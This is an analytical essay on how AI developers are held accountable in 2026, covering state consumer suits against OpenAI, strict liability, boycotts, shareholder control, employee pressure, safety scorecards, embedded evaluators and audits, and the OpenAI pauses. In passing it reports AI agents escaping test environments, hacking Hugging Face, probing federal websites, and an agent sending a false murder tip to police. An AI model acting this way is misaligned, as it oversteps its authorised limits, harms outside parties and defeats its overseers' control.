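AI developers can face consequences without new legislation. States can sue them under existing consumer laws, customers can leave, shareholders can vote, employees can quit, and outside evaluators can publish what they find. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, depends on whether these groups can get answers and whether the company faces consequences when the answers are bad, and the groups differ widely on both.

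| Who asks | What they can learn | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general and private plaintiffs | Internal documents and sworn testimony, if the case gets that far | Damages, penalties and court orders |
| Customers | What the company publishes, and what they notice themselves | Lost sales |
| Shareholders | What the company tells investors | Votes, if their shares carry enough of them, and a lower share price |
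| Employees | Much of what happens inside the company | Resignations and public criticism |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement with the developer covers | Bad publicity, within the limits of that agreement |

### Safety statements as consumer claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026), Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona's suit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

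Families who sue over a death normally have to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it. The eight states are using consumer protection law, which also covers what a company says about its product. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and not disclosing known risks. Under many such laws, a state can win without showing that a false statement injured a particular person. A developer could then be liable for a false safety claim about an AI model, just as a manufacturer could be for falsely claiming that a car seat had passed a crash test. This partly solves the timing problem with accountability for catastrophes, because a court doesn't have to wait for a disaster to judge whether a statement was misleading.

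Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. That demand concerns existential risk much more than the safety of teenagers. It would also be hard for a judge to apply, since researchers do not agree on what would demonstrate alignment.

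Public opinion could easily have influenced these suits. All eight states elect their attorneys general, who sued less than three weeks before the November election. A Platformer article, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), notes that seven of the eight are Republicans, so the president's dismissal of AI fears did not stop members of his own party from suing the best-known AI company. But only eight states took part, compared with the 42 attorneys general who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, the Canadian province of British Columbia did so in September, and dozens of private suits are under way.

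Such suits can lead to large settlements and safer products, but they can take years. In August 2026, about three years after the states sued, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Frontier models change so quickly that a ruling three years from now would concern products that OpenAI no longer sells, although documents that came out during the case could still be useful.

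These lawsuits could also make companies say less about safety. A developer that expects to be held liable for misleading safety statements can make its products safer, or it can replace specific promises with vague ones.

### Who should pay when nobody was careless

Lawsuits over AI would be much easier to win under strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places must compensate anyone their tiger hurts, however strong the cage was.

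In most injury cases, courts apply negligence rather than strict liability. If an AI agent emptied a small firm's bank account, the firm would have to show under negligence what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, and that this developer did not take them. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent took the money.

The most obvious argument for strict liability is that victims cannot see the developer's evidence about its precautions. Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a risky model. Suppose a release would earn $50 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, even after every reasonable precaution. The expected damage is $100 million. A company liable only for negligence would release the model, because it took those precautions and would owe nothing. A strictly liable company would expect to lose $50 million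 and would wait.

Strict liability can, however, prevent a release that would make society better off. It would do so in the same example if users stood to gain $200 million in benefits that the company could not charge for.

Kahn names three other drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it could push AI companies into their customers' markets. It might not deter the worst harms because a company can only pay what it has. A developer whose model could cause $10 trillion of damage has no more to lose from a lawsuit than one whose model could cause just enough damage to bankrupt it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Strict liability would be hard on open-source developers because they give their models away and cannot control or charge for what people do with them. And if a developer had to pay for harm caused by a customer's product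 that used its model, it might prefer to build the product itself.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution to the first problem. When a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, courts could add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, which would make near misses expensive. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

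American courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, so judges could in principle extend it to some uses of AI. A legislature could do so more predictably.

### What customers say and what they buy

People tell pollsters they are uneasy about AI, but their spending on it shows little sign of this. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, already more than the $90 billion expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. In April, Axios observed in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* that growing skepticism had not changed how the heads of AI companies talked about their products.

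On August 18, the research organization Just Capital surveyed 1,000 American adults online for *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. Seventy-eight percent of daily AI users supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72 percent of all respondents. The sample was not random and the 6-point gap is small, but there is no sign in the results that people who rely on AI want it to develop faster.

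People can use AI and still consistently want it slowed down. One person who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool without slowing AI down, whereas a slowdown would apply to everyone. Some people also feel they have no choice. Axios describes a 20-year-old student who thinks she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics. Sales are therefore a poor measure of whether the public approves of how a developer behaves.

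If a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month canceled in protest, the company would lose $240 million a year, or about a quarter of one percent of the $100 billion that the two companies earn together. A settlement as large as Meta's would cost either company at least 18 percent of a year's revenue.

Customers can still get a company to change course if enough of them act at once. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to let it use Claude without restrictions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. Within days, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added limits on surveillance to it. The boycott targeted a specific decision that OpenAI could reverse,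 and customers could switch to a rival product whose maker had just made the opposite decision. A protest about existential risk would usually lack both advantages. OpenAI's employees had also objected to the deal, so customer pressure may not fully explain the change.

Business customers have more bargaining power than individuals, and a large bank or hospital can demand evidence before it signs a contract. But many big companies say little publicly about how they handle AI themselves. In August, Just Capital checked what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies disclosed on nine AI-related issues.

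- 498 companies disclosed nothing on any of the nine issues.
- 26 percent disclosed that their board oversees AI. That is about 260 companies, and 119 of them disclosed nothing else.
- 14 percent had a policy or principle that mentioned human oversight.
- 10 percent had one that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation.
- Salesforce was the only company that disclosed something on all nine issues.

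Most of these companies buy AI rather than train frontier models, so the figures are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, though both were in the sample. They suggest that few corporate customers have publicly committed to standards that they would then need to demand from their suppliers, though a company can set strict terms in a private contract. Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026) describes an earlier review in which 37 percent of 110 companies disclosed principles for responsible AI. That figure may be higher only because the review covered a different selection of companies and used a broader question.

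### What shareholders can decide

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Public companies normally have to answer to their shareholders, but Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no control. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a separate company carries 50.1 percent of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

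The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be changed.

This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to cut safety spending and raise profits, but equally from shareholders who think it is being reckless, including any pension fund whose members are worried about AI. The trustees are meant to look after the public's interests, but the public cannot choose or remove them.

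Public shareholders will still be able to sell, and a falling share price hurts employees and founders who own stock. Shareholders can also sue if the company misleads them.

Investors can also care about safety because employees do. An OpenAI investor told Axios that the heads of AI companies have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). If that view is common, investors may support safety measures they would not otherwise have chosen.

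### Why employees have so much leverage

Senior AI researchers are hard to replace, and rival companies would gladly hire them. Some have received pay offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The clearest case of staff pressure in 2026 came when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to the political group Leading the Future after some researchers openly criticized it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the dispute, starting on June 1, when a senior executive showed employees a draft blog post on AI policy. Many employees had already made political donations of their own, and Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that these went to the side Anthropic supported.

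Employees also told Curi that they had helped to change OpenAI's position on regulation. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. A spokesperson said instead that OpenAI bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. All three accounts could be partly true. Brockman's decision about his donation is easier to attribute to employees, because they had objected to that particular group and he gave up a payment to it.

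This influence has limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A leak can break a reasonable rule and also inform the public, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is punishing the leak or the criticism.

Employees are also a poor substitute for the public. Nobody elected them, and many own shares in the company they are criticizing. Their demands in 2026 happened to be close to what most Americans told pollsters they wanted, but where their interests differ from the public's, such as on whether AI should replace other people's jobs, they could use the same leverage against what most people want.

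### Grading the companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lets outsiders compare nine AI developers. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The companies did worst on plans for existential safety, where none got more than a D+.

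The grades depend on debatable choices. The institute is a campaigning group, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. A company can also score well for openness about practices that the experts dislike. Anthropic kept its C+ in an edition that included a recommendation to reverse a recent change to its safety policy.

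The index cannot punish anyone, so its influence depends on the customers, recruits, journalists and legislators who read it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. This looks like a response to the index, but legal deadlines are a stronger incentive than a grade, and the institute points out that several companies published fuller frameworks as such deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

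### Evaluators inside the building

Scorecards rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. In autumn 2026, the two leading American developers let outside evaluators see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

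Altman had made a similar promise on September 12, after Anthropic announced its plan. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research published its own details in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

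| Agreement | Size or length | What the evaluator examines | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | A wide range of internal information, through employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Apollo Research can explain publicly what limited its work |
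| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's program is narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot may lead to something bigger, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge.

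Delays and redactions have legitimate uses. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a delay also lets a company present its own version first, and it can postpone the publication of a damaging finding until after a legislature votes.

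Control over an evaluation's scope may matter more than control over the final text. Readers can see where a paragraph was blacked out, but nothing in the text will show them which questions the agreement ruled out. Apollo Research's right to describe its limits is valuable because it can tell readers what it could not investigate.

These evaluators have less independence than bank examiners, who have a legal right to be in a bank and cannot be asked to leave, while METR, Apollo Research and the others are there because a developer invited them. Transluce will be a test of whether this affects what evaluators report. In September, working from outside OpenAI, it reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a Department of Education website, a claim OpenAI had not confirmed at the time. Two months later, it agreed to work inside the company. If its reports become milder,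 readers will have to ask whether it found fewer problems or softened its criticism to keep its access.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers cannot earn justified trust just by publishing more information. Some relevant information should stay confidential, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. When a company reports on its own tests, readers cannot tell whether it softened or left out bad results. In other industries, letting companies check their own work has a mixed record at best.

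Brundage and colleagues propose audits of AI companies in which independent experts examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can use. The experts would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how it makes decisions about safety. An auditor who tests only one model may miss a danger that comes from how the company runs it.

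They also describe four levels of assurance and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 1 is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2 requires more confidential access and less trust in the company's word. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to level 2 than Transluce's review of one set of tests at OpenAI.

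Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would gain if developers had to commission more audits. The paper acknowledges the related problem of auditors who depend on the companies they audit. It recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for ways to pay auditors without relying on the developer.

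A disclosure in October supports the case for outside access to companies' internal records, because even a fully open company cannot report an incident it has not found. Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Kahn reports that the agent had done this months earlier, and that Anthropic seems to have noticed only when it searched its old logs. The White House then ordered frontier AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help anyone affected, which was the closest the administration had come to a binding demand.

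### Why OpenAI paused

Comparing a decision that slowed a company down with one that gave it more freedom can help show whether public opinion makes developers change course. OpenAI made the first kind of decision when it paused part of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Both pauses were expensive.

The first followed the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model with such capabilities can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

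OpenAI cited these two developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, when it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring models took about 20 percent as much computing power as running them.

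The incident and the test results explain the timing well. Anthropic also paused some evaluations after its own models escaped, which is consistent with incidents leading to pauses. OpenAI's existing rules also required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires protections during development once a model reaches the critical level. The company's leaders could have rejected the safety staff's recommendations, so the rule made a pause likely but not inevitable.

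Public pressure was probably weaker then than it later became, because AI did not rise sharply among the public's priorities until the autumn and Jacob Coxon had not yet resigned from Anthropic. But OpenAI may have acted because it expected a bad reaction. It had hacked another company, which could sue, and it knew that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A company that feared courts and officials would have acted the same way as one sincerely concerned about safety.

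The second pause is harder to interpret because it came in the middle of the September warnings and accounts of its timing conflict. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after it disclosed on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, which would suggest a reaction to bad publicity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from September 20 to October 1 and said it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, the pause began five days before the disclosure, so public reaction to it cannot have caused the pause.

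The earlier warnings could still have contributed. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and Altman had just called for a slowdown himself, so carrying on as normal after another incident would have been embarrassing. The president pushed the other way, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Competition also made a pause less attractive. On October 13, less than two weeks after OpenAI resumed, Meta said its new model had reached the frontier. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen something less disruptive than stopping its most important work. OpenAI also kept some restrictions afterwards, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. The incidents therefore seem to be the main cause of both pauses. Public and political pressure more likely affected the length of the second pause or how OpenAI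 announced it.

### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

By contrast, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The promise had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

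Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular public reports on risk and some outside review. The index gives it credit for committing to third-party audits.

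Competition is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation. Critics can accept this explanation and still object, because a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors.

A government demand is a less likely cause. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon that same week, but it was over how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic lost the contract rather than give in. The lack of government action mattered more, since Anthropic would have found a pause easier to accept if the law had required it of everyone. Some laws may even have encouraged a weaker promise. California had just begun to penalize developers that did not follow their own published safety frameworks, which makes an ambitious framework riskier to publish. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Anthropic.

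Neither public concern nor the resignations Barrett had reported the week before prevented the change. Few people ranked AI among their main issues, and fewer still would have known what a Responsible Scaling Policy was. Anthropic suffered no obvious harm afterwards. Its revenue kept growing, it benefited from that week's boycott, and it stayed at the top of the safety index.

Concern was high and salience low in both February and August, so neither can explain why Anthropic loosened its rules and the other company stopped work. The most visible difference between the two cases is the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim outside the company and an obvious remedy, whereas Anthropic's change concerned an emergency that had not happened yet.

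The comparison is far from perfect because the companies and the decisions were very different. OpenAI stopped some of its work for weeks and then resumed, while Anthropic gave up a promise that might have required it to stop for much longer. OpenAI might have loosened a similar promise in August, and Anthropic might have paused after a similar attack.

Public pressure explains the promises to give evaluators access better than it explains either of these decisions. Altman made his promise four days after Coxon's posts, when a rival had just made the same offer. OpenAI announced the narrower program in November, after the election. The company may have found full access harder to arrange than Altman expected, or it may have felt less need to offer it. If OpenAI expands the pilot in a month when AI is getting little news coverage, the first explanation will look more likely.
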